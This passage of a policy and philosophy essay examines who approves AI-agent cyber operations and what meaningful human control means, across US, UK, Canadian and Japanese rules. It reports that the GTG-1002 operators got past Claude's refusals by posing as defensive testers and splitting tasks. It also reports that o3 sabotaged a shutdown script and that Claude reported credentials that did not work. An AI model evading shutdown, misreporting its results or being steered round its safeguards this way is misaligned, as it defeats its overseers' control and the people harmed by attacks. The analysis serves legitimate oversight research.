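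None of these notices lets Congress stop an operation before it starts. The notices also depend on the armed forces' own estimates of risk, which are harder to make when an agent chooses its own route through a network. An AI agent can also do a lot in 48 hours. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

### NSPM-11 and military AI

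Trump signed a broader memorandum on AI on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to remove unnecessary barriers to using it. Commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable for ensuring that this use is lawful and respects civil liberties. The memorandum replaces one that Joe Biden issued in 2024, along with the guidance issued under it.

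NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be "controllable", which means that someone or something can monitor what a system does and its effects, and can correct it when needed. A person on the loop could meet this definition, and perhaps another machine could too. The definition does not require anyone to approve an action beforehand. The public text does not specify who may approve a cyber operation, whether or not agents run it. A classified annex was due within 90 days and may address this.

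The memorandum also gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, which has so far excluded cyber systems. The update could extend the policy to them, though NSPM-11 does not call for this.

One provision requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects commanders from having a supplier switch off a system during a battle, but it also removes an outside check. Anthropic ended GTG-1002's access to Claude by banning its accounts. If a US agency misused a model in a similar way, the company that made it could not do the same, and only someone inside the government could stop the misuse.

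In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US privacy group, said the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. The complaint about removing guardrails needs qualifying for cyber operations, because the public text does not change the approval rules, which are set out in mostly secret documents.

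### Private companies and the August 2026 memorandum

The newest US rules are among the most explicit about approval. On 12 August 2026 Trump ordered a programme in which vetted American companies hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) gives approval power to two executive directors, one each from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, who must coordinate with each other.

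The company first collects threat information from its clients and from government agencies, then proposes an operation in a standard package. The directors must review every package and give the company written approval and direction before it acts, whether the operation is for surveillance or effects. Including surveillance is sensible, because the memorandum defines it to include some manipulation and temporary disruption of the target's systems where the work requires it.

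The directors cannot authorise an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The public text does not name anyone who can authorise such an operation.

A company that discovers it has gone beyond what the directors approved, for example by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop, limit the damage to privacy and notify the programme's coordination centre immediately. It must also give notice if it comes to believe that an approved operation may lead to one of the forbidden outcomes. It may have to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract.

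These conditions allow more control than a signature alone. Each approval is written and specific to a package, and the company must stop when it finds that events no longer match the plan. But that duty begins only when the company notices. A human team that mistakenly enters the wrong server may realise it within minutes. If agents are working through hundreds of servers overnight, the company may not find out until morning, unless its software checks each new machine against the approved scope.

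The memorandum does not mention AI agents, so its public text does not prevent a company from proposing an operation that agents will run. It directs the coordination centre to use automation to streamline the programme where appropriate, and it sets no fixed term for an approval. The workflow must conform to a classified annex, and the detailed operating procedures were due by 11 October 2026. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the August text lacked "key details that will make or break the effort".

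The directors must report on the programme to two White House officials within 180 days and then every year, but the memorandum requires no report to Congress. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, finds that the approval process resembles NSPM-13 in many respects. An important difference is that most of the August memorandum is public. It states repeatedly that the companies act under the government's control, which will matter if a foreign state claims that a company's acts are those of the United States.

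### Britain, Canada and Japan

The British government runs many of its offensive operations through the National Cyber Force, a partnership between the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence. *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*, which the force published in 2023, describes the force's operations as "accountable, precise, and calibrated". It explains these principles in some detail, including the role of ministers, independent oversight and Parliament, but gives little information about individual operations.

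British law regulates some kinds of hacking more strictly than others. An intelligence agency generally needs a warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to hack a device for information if there is a link to the British Islands. A secretary of state decides whether to issue the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve that decision. In urgent cases the judge's approval can come up to three working days after the warrant is issued. The warrant normally lasts six months, and ministers can renew it with a judge's approval.

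For other acts abroad, an agency such as GCHQ can use section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994. A secretary of state can authorise a particular act, or all acts of a certain description, for six months at a time. No judge has to agree beforehand, though the Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects the use of these powers afterwards. So a British agency may need a judge's approval to copy files from a laptop in London, but only a minister's to disable a server in another country. Most of this difference arises because the law developed to protect the privacy of people in Britain, but it looks odd given that a mistake in disabling a server could do more harm than a mistake in copying files.

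Canada has a separate regime for what it calls active cyber operations, in which the Communications Security Establishment, its signals intelligence agency, disrupts or interferes with foreign targets. Under the CSE Act of 2019, the defence minister authorises these operations for up to a year at a time, and the foreign minister must have requested or consented to the authorisation. The agency may not direct the operations at Canadians, or cause death or bodily harm intentionally or through criminal negligence. An independent commissioner must approve the agency's authorisations to collect foreign intelligence, but not those for active operations.

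A Canadian authorisation can cover whole classes of activity. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency examined the early authorisations, which were for operations run by people, and found that the applications did not give ministers enough detail to appreciate the scope of what they were approving. A minister who approved a class of activities could hardly be said to have decided on a particular intrusion carried out months later.

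Japan has gone furthest in requiring independent approval before an operation. Laws passed in May 2025 allow the police, and in serious cases the armed forces on the prime minister's order, to enter and disable computers used for attacks on Japan, including computers abroad. They normally need prior approval from an independent commission, but if there is no time, they can act first and notify it afterwards. The laws take effect in stages, with full operation due in 2027, so there is little record to judge yet. The emergency exception could matter a great deal, since much of this work consists of stopping attacks already under way.

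The main rules compare as follows.

| Who acts | Who approves | What the approval covers | How long it lasts | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US armed forces | The president, or the defence secretary under delegated powers | Operations within classified limits | Not public | Notices and briefings to congressional committees |
| Vetted US companies | Two executive directors | One operations package | No fixed term in the public text | The directors' yearly report to the White House |
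| UK agencies, hacking for information with a British link | A secretary of state and a judicial commissioner | The activity described in the warrant | Six months, renewable | Investigatory Powers Commissioner and a parliamentary committee |
| UK agencies, other acts abroad | A secretary of state | One act, an operation or a class of acts | Six months, renewable | The same |
| Canada's signals intelligence agency, active operations | The defence minister, with the foreign minister's request or consent | Activities or classes of activities | Up to one year | An independent review agency and a committee of parliamentarians |
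| Japanese police and armed forces | An independent commission, and the prime minister for the armed forces | A measure against an attacker's computers | Tied to the measure | The commission, which reports to parliament |

All of these rules require approval before an operation or a group of operations. As published, none of them requires the approving official to decide again when the hackers move from one machine to the next. Of the six, the US programme for companies and the Japanese law tie approval most closely to a particular operation.

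### China and Russia

Little is public about how China or Russia authorises cyber operations, and neither government has published anything like the British or Canadian rules. Outsiders know a fair amount about the organisations involved, such as China's Ministry of State Security and Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, mostly from US indictments, leaks and the work of security companies. Documents leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, show that it sold stolen data and hacking services to police and intelligence agencies. The documents contain more detail about what customers bought than about who had to approve an intrusion.

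US intelligence agencies concluded in January 2017 that Vladimir Putin had ordered the campaign to influence the 2016 US election, part of which relied on hacked emails. This is evidence that Russia's top political leadership authorised one campaign, but it does not show what the GRU's officers could decide for themselves once they were inside a network. Whether a state publishes rules is also weak evidence of how strictly it controls its hackers, since a secret service can enforce strict rules without publishing them or ignore the rules it has published.

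### What the US Army lets its agents do

The US Army has said more than most armed forces about how it supervises AI agents. In April 2026, Army Cyber Command set up a small team, Task Force Lexington, to build agents for jobs its people already do, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By August the command had 17 teams of agents working daily on the Pentagon's own network, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said at the time that people were responsible for all risk and that he had not "turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf".

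Eubank said in October that the command was treating each agent as a basic human operator with narrow permissions, and that none had yet strayed (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). People check the agents' work and retrain the agents before their next task. Eubank wants to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time" as the agents learn.

A governance board inside the command decides which tasks an agent may do without supervision and which still need a person. Eubank said, "All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop". But the arrangements that *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) describes are closer to what is usually called human-on-the-loop, because personnel watch the agents perform routine tasks and each team of agents checks in with its human team daily.

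A daily check-in that works well for a junior analyst could miss a great deal when the analyst is an AI agent, because the agent works much faster. Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, each check-in would have to cover about three months of an officer's work. This was presumably his most impressive example, and most tasks will show a smaller gain. The people who hold the check-ins may also read the logs during the day.

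The board's decisions are also a kind of approval, but they cover types of task. Once the board has cleared an agent to do a job alone, nobody has to approve each instance. This is a reasonable way to build trust, and armies do much the same with recruits. But it depends on how good the board's evidence is that the agent will behave on an enemy's network as it did on the Army's own. Most of the work the command has described in any detail took place in a sandbox or on the Pentagon's network, where mistakes are easier to see and reverse.

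A planned tool called ECHOTRIBBLE is meant to go further. The command's technology centre runs the project with the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center in Georgia. According to the Center's public page for the project, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". It is meant to move through infrastructure by itself, find targets and neutralise them, according to public records described in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026). In one example from the project's slides, the software lands on a laptop, finds the other devices on the network, and makes versions of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows computer.

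*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports that leaked documents for potential contractors also describe the project as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily, disabling it completely or deleting the threat from it, so the effects could range from a nuisance to permanent damage.

Under "minimal human oversight", a commander could still approve the target, the time and the permitted effects before releasing the software. The tool requested on the public page must also be able to work in air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. An agent in such a system may have no way to request permission from a human. The commander's first approval may then be the only one a human gives, and any later approval checkpoint would have to be in the agent's own code.

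According to its slides, the project was due to have a prototype around 23 November 2026, about six months after work was due to start. No delivery seems to have been reported by early December. The date already looked unlikely in the autumn, because the organisers did not choose the winning bid from the 65 initial submissions until 8 October, and they still needed a statement of work and a contract. Six months of work would therefore end in April 2027 at the earliest.

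Eubank's assurance describes current practice, while the requirements for ECHOTRIBBLE describe a tool that may not exist yet, so the two are compatible. Together they suggest that the Army wants more autonomy in its cyber operations. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, suggested the same for defence in August. In a talk reported by DefenseScoop, he said the Army's agents for detecting attacks would respond along with a human operator "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously".

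### Whether autonomy weakens democratic oversight

In a 2020 article, written before language-model agents existed, Deeks argues that autonomous cyber operations will take power away from legislatures, which were already struggling to keep up with secret operations run by people.

Part of the problem is that legislators may not know what the systems can do, or even that they exist. Congress needed months to see NSPM-13, which only sets rules about who approves what. Deeks reasons that if the executive resists sharing such rules, it may also resist explaining how much of an operation the machines ran. Legislators who do get the information may not understand it. She recalls that in 2013 the US government admitted it had misdescribed a surveillance programme to a court, partly because parts of the National Security Agency had no shared understanding of how it worked.

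The speed of autonomous tools, which is why governments use them, also makes oversight difficult. Once a government releases a tool that can reach into other countries' networks, it has no opportunity to consult Congress on a particular exchange. Two states could escalate a dispute well before a 48-hour notice arrives. Afterwards, it may be hard to work out what happened, because journalists have no battlefield to visit and it may be unclear why the system acted as it did.

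Deeks also expects influence to shift within governments. Diplomats and justice officials could lose it to the military units that build and operate the tools, and lawyers could lose it to engineers. This would remove some of the people most likely to ask what happens if an operation goes wrong.

Her argument about time proves somewhat less than it first seems to, because the US Congress did not approve individual cyber operations when people ran them at human speed. In most cases, then, autonomy takes away no vote that legislators had. Legislators lose more where an executive used to consult a few leading members informally, and more still if an operation sets off a conflict before anyone outside the executive has heard of it.

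The best reply to Deeks, which she partly makes herself, is that autonomy gives the rest of the government a chance to help set limits, because the designers of an autonomous system have to settle in advance more of the questions that a human team can settle as it goes along. Diplomats and lawyers from several agencies could help write the limits before anyone uses the tool, and a legislature could require a hard stop on escalation, reversible effects, or human confirmation before an attack. Transparent software may also be easier to audit than people, who forget things and protect their colleagues, because an agent can leave a record of every command it ran.

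This reply is convincing for limits that ordinary software can enforce, such as a list of networks that an agent cannot leave, but less so for the agent's judgement. Deeks was writing about algorithms whose builders would try to incorporate the commander's intent. The builders of today's agents mostly give them instructions in ordinary language, and the agents' behaviour also depends on training that no interagency committee has reviewed. Five ministries can agree on the instruction "avoid disrupting civilian services" and still not know what the agent will do if it finds a hospital's records on a military server.

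Good records also help only the people who can see them. The log of a secret operation will be secret, and a committee has to know enough to ask for it. Deeks returned to this problem in her later book, *The Double Black Box*, whose title refers to opaque AI used inside institutions that are already secret. She proposes more technical staff, a commission of cleared experts and wider notice of sensitive operations. These changes would make oversight possible, but only if legislators wanted to carry it out. According to a review in Lawfare, Congress may have little interest in doing so because both parties think AI is essential to competing with China.

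### Who filled the gaps before AI

States normally authorise a large amount of hacking with a few approvals, and did so long before GTG-1002. A British minister could approve a certain kind of operation for six months with one signature, and a Canadian minister could do so for a year. The ministers did not choose which passwords the hackers tried or which servers they entered. GTG-1002's operators supervised their AI agents more closely than many ministers supervise their spies, if supervision is measured only by the number of approvals.

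But trained people did the work between those approvals. In November 2016, US Cyber Command launched Operation Glowing Symphony to wreck the Islamic State group's online media operation. Senior officials had argued beforehand about whether to warn the countries hosting the servers, and the team had prepared for months. NPR later reported that during the operation, an operator trying to get into an account met an unexpected security question asking for a pet's name. An analyst knew the target well enough to supply the answer, which was four digits.

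No senior official needed to approve that answer, and none had, because the analyst knew the target, the purpose of the mission and what the team was allowed to touch. Someone in the room could have said that an account looked wrong, called a lawyer or refused to go on. Officials who approved an operation like this were relying on dozens of later judgements by people who had military training, a supervisor within earshot and a career to lose. When AI agents take over that work, the form the official signs may not change. How much control the official has will then depend on whether software can do what those trained subordinates did.

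## Whether approving a plan controls how it is carried out

The best defence of sparse approvals starts from the way armed forces already work. A general does not approve every shot, yet few people would conclude that the general has no control over the battle. The argument runs as follows:

1. A commander can control a whole operation through a few decisions, provided that subordinates know what the commander intends and what they must not do.
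2. An AI agent that has received the same intent and the same limits stands where a subordinate would stand.
3. So a commander can control an agent through a few approvals, as commanders control a unit.

A good deal of military experience supports the first premise. Armed forces use a method called mission command, in which the commander explains the purpose and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Under NATO's definition, quoted in *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, it requires "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". The defence website War on the Rocks links the method's revival in the US forces after 2012 to Iraq and Afghanistan, where centralised control could not keep up with events. Closer control can also do harm. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where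 a detailed plan with fixed phases nearly led the British to disaster.

The second premise is much less secure. Commanders can give brief orders because their subordinates understand unstated limits, can refuse unlawful orders, report surprises, and know they may be punished. An AI agent has to have these qualities too, or something else has to replace them.

### What a subordinate adds to an order

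Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that delegation does not work with AI agents as it does with people. A subordinate learns a manager's broader reasons through professional training, the organisation's unwritten knowledge, and conversation, in which the manager can ask whether the subordinate sees why something matters. They think none of these channels works reliably with an agent.

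This seems too pessimistic about a model's general knowledge. A language model trained on manuals, court judgments and news reports can usually explain why an attacker should leave a hospital alone. It is less likely to have information about how the last operation annoyed an ally, or about the colonel caring more about secrecy than speed. The analyst in Operation Glowing Symphony knew such things from months of work on the mission. When a model explains a limit well, that is also weaker evidence of how it will act than the same explanation from a colleague of ten years.

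Commanders can write more of the limits down, which helps but doesn't guarantee that an agent will obey them. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research had OpenAI's o3 model work through maths problems on a computer that was about to shut down. The model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The set-up was artificial and o3 is now an old model, so these rates are a poor guide to how current agents behave. They are still a reason to state limits explicitly and not to rely on the statement alone.

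The evidence from actual operations is more encouraging but harder to interpret. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 describes no case in which Claude went ahead without a required approval, though the operators' software may have forced it to wait. Lieutenant General Eubank said that none of Army Cyber Command's agents had strayed either, but they worked under narrow permissions and regular checks, so their record does not show how they would behave on an enemy's network with only four approvals.

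Developers train AI agents to refuse some orders. GTG-1002 got around Claude's refusals by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. People can be deceived too, but a military hacker generally knows who the employer is and can discuss with colleagues what the separate tasks are for. A government could also have a model trained to refuse less, which is harder to do with a human officer.

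An agent could be better than a person at reporting, because it can log every command and send an alert within seconds. Its summary may still be wrong, as when Claude reported credentials that did not work. It also has to recognise a surprise before it can report one. For example, if it does not know that a server's owner matters, it will not mention that the owner has changed.

Punishment has no close equivalent for AI agents. Army Cyber Command retrains its agents between tasks, which may correct later behaviour, but the prospect of prison cannot deter them. Baum and colleagues point out that the economic theory of delegation assumes an agent with its own interests, which can be aligned through the right incentives. They think the problem with AI is instead that the system may have picked up dispositions that depart from its instructions. Neither a bonus nor a court martial would correct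 those dispositions. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, proposes the law on commanders' liability for their troops as a model for human control over weapons. That law requires commanders to prevent or punish crimes, and only the part about prevention carries over easily to AI.

The second premise is therefore false as stated, but the argument may hold without it. An agent does not have to resemble a lieutenant if it reliably responds to what the commander has reason to want, and if somebody understands it well enough to know that it will. The most influential philosophical account of meaningful human control sets roughly these two conditions.

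### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) begins with a theory of moral responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza asked what kind of control makes people responsible for their everyday actions. They called it guidance control and gave it two conditions.

Under the first condition, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons. In a broad enough range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to do otherwise and act on it. Someone with severe agoraphobia may fail this condition because they see that a person outside needs rescuing but cannot leave the house. Under the second condition, the process must be the person's own. The person has to see that their choices affect the world and that others may react to them because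 of this. Brainwashing fails this condition, but tossing a coin to settle an important matter meets it, because someone who knowingly relies on a coin cannot blame it afterwards.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine that people act through as part of the process, so they adapt both conditions to it.

Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They explain "respond" with Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you see Roger Federer win match point on television and conclude that he is this year's Wimbledon champion. In fact rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. Federer then goes on to win. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but you would have held it even if he had lost, so you did not know it. Applied to an agent that has to tell whether a server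 belongs to a hospital, tracking the facts means:

- if the server belonged to a hospital, the agent would classify it as a hospital's;
- if it did not, the agent would not.

The agent must also track the relevant people's reasons, so that if they had reason to leave the server alone, it would do so. It does not have to be infallible, but people may need to set a minimum level of reliability.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for it. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice, as a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash traces back to the decision to drink. If programmers know a system's weaknesses but think its use is the commander's business, while the commander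 accepts responsibility but overrates the system, no one person meets both requirements, so the system is outside meaningful human control.

On this account, an operation can be under control even if nobody presses a button during it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the legal scholar Mark Roorda that control does not require a person to be close to the act in space or time. A commander who deploys a weapon only where it will behave as intended may control it without approving individual attacks. But they think Roorda relies too much on existing military procedures, which can require a general to know certain things without ensuring that the general does. These include how well the weapon can comply with the law in the setting where it is used, whether an enemy could take it over, and whether anyone could switch it off in time.

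On this account, a person who approves by reflex also lacks control, because the approval affects the operation but the operation does not respond to that person's reasons. We cannot tell from the number of approvals whether GTG-1002's operators had control. We would need to know what would have happened if their reasons had been different, for example whether Claude would have spared one department of a victim company if the operators had wanted it spared.

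Control in this sense can serve bad ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may satisfy both conditions. The relevant reasons may be those of a designer or lawmaker rather than the operator. This makes the account flexible, but two people applying it to the same operation can disagree because they are considering different people's reasons.

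### Which reasons an agent should follow

In later work on which reasons count, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish proximal reasons, which are close to a particular action, from distal ones, such as plans and values. Baum and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that slows and gives way correctly but ignores the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A cyber agent could likewise obey an instruction to enter a server while defeating the wider plan, perhaps by using up a secret technique that its commander was saving for a crisis. Approving the break-in usually conveys the proximal reason but not the distal one, which has to reach the agent some other way.

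Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in the account in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. According to Kozlovski (2025) in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, the proposal is that a system should track good reasons, whether or not those reasons motivate its user. Kozlovski's counterexample is a gambler who tells a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. His decision is terrible, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse. The proposal would also seem to imply that GTG-1002's operators could never have had meaningful control over a theft, however obedient their agents were. It may be the right standard for deciding whether a system should run at all, but it is less useful for determining who was directing the system.

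*Meaningful human control* (2021) proposes properties that developers can build into a system to meet the two conditions. One is an explicit moral operating domain, which defines the situations where the system may act. For a cyber agent, this could be a list of permitted networks and effects.

Kozlovski argues that all these refinements leave a problem unsolved, because reasons often do not settle what to do. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they are not equally good either. Agents on a network will face smaller choices of this kind. Taking a few more files brings more intelligence and more risk of discovery, and the commander's intent may not specify how to weigh one against the other. Whatever the agent then does, it is not following the commander's reasons, because none of them decides the matter. This is a good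 argument for a checkpoint, because a person who approves at such a point makes a decision that nobody could have derived from the plan.

Whether control comes in degrees also matters. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account to scientific research, finds it unclear whether they meant control to be all-or-nothing. Degrees make more sense for long operations, since an agent may follow its commander's reasons about targets very well but follow those about secrecy badly.

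### The thermostat objection

Wood (2026), in *Ethics and Information Technology*, argues that the tracking condition is too strict. He imagines a smart thermostat that learns to keep his office at what feels to him like 72°F (22°C). One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, even though a colleague whose medical condition makes cold dangerous is coming to a meeting. Wood had a moral reason to keep the room warm, and the thermostat did not respond to it. He thinks the thermostat was still under his control and that he simply forgot about his colleague.

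He adds that a person who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun but uses it with gross negligence. Nothing in international law requires a weapon to track reasons, and he thinks machines do not decide anything.

Wood argues that people control a machine through limits they set beforehand, such as restrictions on its equipment, where and when it works, and which targets it may select. If they understand the machine and can reasonably foresee the results, it is "will-extending", and they control it even when they cannot call it back. With a "will-offloading" system, people defer to the machine's recommendations, so in Wood's view they may formally take every decision and still control nothing. Many approval checkpoints carry this risk, since the agent proposes the step and the person responds.

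The disagreement is partly about words. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the thermostat tracks the reason Wood gave it but fails to track another, the colleague's health. Wood calls this control badly used and they might call it incomplete control, but the mistake traces back to Wood on either view.

Wood's argument applies less easily to AI agents than he suggests. A thermostat can only heat or cool a room, and a drone with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. An agent that writes its own code has a far wider range of possible actions, and a list of forbidden ones may miss some. Wood also assumes that people keep ultimate control over a machine's programs, and he excludes systems that go on learning in the field. His case is strongest for agents inside hard technical limits and much weaker for those limited only by written instructions.

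### Three test cases

The definitions come apart most clearly in cases where approval, understanding and good results do not go together.

In a hypothetical operation, AI agents work through a foreign network and ask a captain to approve each of 300 steps. The requests are in technical language she cannot follow, and she approves them all. She would also have approved a request to disable a hospital. She can stop the operation at any time, but she cannot tell when she should. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (2026) criticises the belief that having a human authorise an attack is enough to make a meaningful legal assessment possible. The captain's case shows why that belief is wrong. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the operation could still be under control if an engineer elsewhere understood the agents and accepted responsibility for what they did, but the captain's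 approvals would not contribute to that control.

Another officer studies a network for a week. She lists ten servers that the agents may enter, allows them only to copy files, and has separate software block everything outside those limits. The operation will end after six hours. She starts it and boards a plane. She has given only one approval, yet she seems to have far more control than the captain. Now suppose that in the third hour the victim moves a hospital's appointment system onto one of the ten servers. Wood would say that she still controls the agents and accepted some risk of this happening. Under the tracking condition, her control has weakened because the agents will carry on as if nothing had changed. The copy-only limit still keeps the agents from changing or deleting the appointments, so a well-chosen limit can prevent harm that its author did not foresee.

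An operator who has read the plan carefully tells an agent to stay out of civilian systems. The agent never checks whether a machine is civilian, but it enters none because all the civilian machines on this network run an old operating system that its tools cannot attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case, an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It classified every new picture correctly, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The agent fails the tracking condition because it would have entered the civilian machines if they had run newer software. For Wood, the answer would presumably depend on whether the operator chose those tools because they could not attack the civilian machines, which would count as setting a limit, or did not know this and was lucky.

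The earliest definition is among the least useful for detecting luck. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for the Modern War Institute, lists the three elements that Article 36 proposed in 2013: the people responsible must have adequate information about the target and the effects, a person must start the attack by a positive action, and those responsible must be accountable. All three concern people, so the lucky agent's operator could meet them.

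The table applies these definitions, and those from the weapons debate, to the three cases, even though some of the definitions do not cover cyber operations.

| Definition | Officer who approves everything | Planner who leaves | Lucky agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2013) | No control: lacks information | Control, if the launch counts as starting the attack | Control, on the face of it |
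| Roff and Moyes | No control | No control: nobody can intervene in time | No control: the agent is not predictable |
| Horowitz and Scharre | No control: the decision is not informed | Control, if the agents are well tested | Depends on whether testing exposed the luck |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No control | No control, unless the limits settle each target | No control: the operator does not know where the agent fails |
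| US directive | Doubtful: operators need training | Control, if the agents keep to the intended time and area | Depends on testing |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | None through her; possibly through someone else | Control, while the limits fit the facts | No control |
| Wood | No control: she defers to the machine | Control | Control only if the operator knew what kept the agent out |

The captain doesn't have control under any of the definitions, although she approves the most. The definitions disagree about the planner, mainly over whether someone must be able to step in later. The lucky agent is the hardest case in practice, because its log would look the same as a reliable agent's. To tell them apart, testers would have to change the network, for example by putting newer software on the civilian machines, and see whether the agent still stayed out of them.

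### Authorising acts in advance

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, has proposed a formal version of what the planner does, called an "advance control directive". A commander uses it to authorise a machine's future acts before an operation in which people will be unable to intervene. Devitt modelled it on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide, and lists autonomous counter-cyber operations as one of its less controversial uses.

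Most of the work comes before anyone signs the directive. The commander, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts run the system through many scenarios. They slow down fast operations, such as cyber countermeasures, until people can follow each decision, and speed up slow ones so that people stay attentive. The directive then records, among other things, what the system can do, the conditions it needs, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which functions, and what the system must log.

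Devitt expects orders to machines to spell out more options than orders to people, with approved courses of action for a wide range of situations, whereas a human subordinate needs room to interpret an order and get the job done. Devitt in effect accepts much of the case against the second premise, since written detail replaces the subordinate's unstated knowledge.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging, with much evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations go deep enough to cover what actually happens. Devitt replies that machines, unlike people, can be limited, and that an autonomous system will not change its mind about the agreement or deviate from the authorised acts. That assumption was fair for many of the systems that militaries had in 2023, but it is a poor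 one for agents built on language models, which can carry out a task in ways that nobody listed.

The comparison does help in judging the person who signs. A patient's directive carries less weight if it followed a single casual conversation, and misleading information can undermine it. By the same standard, a commander's approval carries very little weight if it followed a two-page briefing written to win that approval.

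Baum and colleagues propose a less final kind of advance authorisation. A person sets an agenda of rules, values and escalation conditions, meaning the circumstances in which the agent must stop and ask. After each run, the person inspects the logs and the agent's justifications and revises the agenda for the next one. The planner could have set a rule that the agents must stop and ask when a server's function changes. That rule would have alerted somebody to the hospital, provided that the agents noticed the change and somebody was there to answer.

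In Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, Trabucco similarly argues that the limits commanders set on area, targets and time can matter more than last-minute intervention, and that operators may have the least control of anyone involved. But she warns that commanders rarely know fully how a system will perform, and that no test can predict every outcome against an enemy who adapts.

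### Building intent into earlier stages

In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that a final approval usually comes too late. By the time a strike reaches a person for approval, they say, algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, so the person can choose only from the remaining options. Requiring approval at every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive, so they want to build the commander's intent into the software from the start.

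GTG-1002's approvals had this problem, since Claude had already picked a weakness and written the code to exploit it by the time it asked for permission to break in. The operator could have stopped that break-in by refusing, but would not have learned from the request which other routes Claude had passed over.

Annett and Giordano borrow from signal processing to describe their remedy, representing an agent's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f). Low frequencies stand for slow-changing influences such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and high frequencies stand for quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part of the spectrum according to the mission and the acceptable risk. Applying W(f) to A(f) gives S(f), the system's actual behaviour. They also plan to use fuzzy logic, which allows values between true and false, so that authority can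 shift gradually between person and machine.

So far this is more a metaphor than a method, because the essay does not explain how to measure the frequency of a decision such as copying a password file and reports no test. The caption to its diagram also defines S differently, as supervisory constraints. A deeper problem is that slow-changing behaviour is not necessarily what the commander wanted. If an agent misunderstood its goal at the outset and steadily pursued the wrong one for six hours, its error would be low-frequency, and a filter designed to preserve stable objectives would let it through.

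The proposal still includes approvals. A related article from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, where Annett and Giordano both work, keeps human approval for "commitment-sensitive decisions", where it can provide legal clarity and control over escalation. In a cyber operation, these decisions would presumably include the move from scanning to breaking in, where GTG-1002 already had a checkpoint. Another of the institute's articles on the model identifies passive oversight and diffuse responsibility as the most dangerous conditions. Annett and Giordano would also have humans guide which targets the agents consider and how they rank them, before the approval request arrives.

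## What happens between approval points

An approval can only stop acts that have not happened yet. An operation's coverage is the share of its harmful acts that a person must approve before they take effect. If agents commit ten harmful acts and a person has to approve four of them beforehand, coverage is 40 percent.

### What a checkpoint covers

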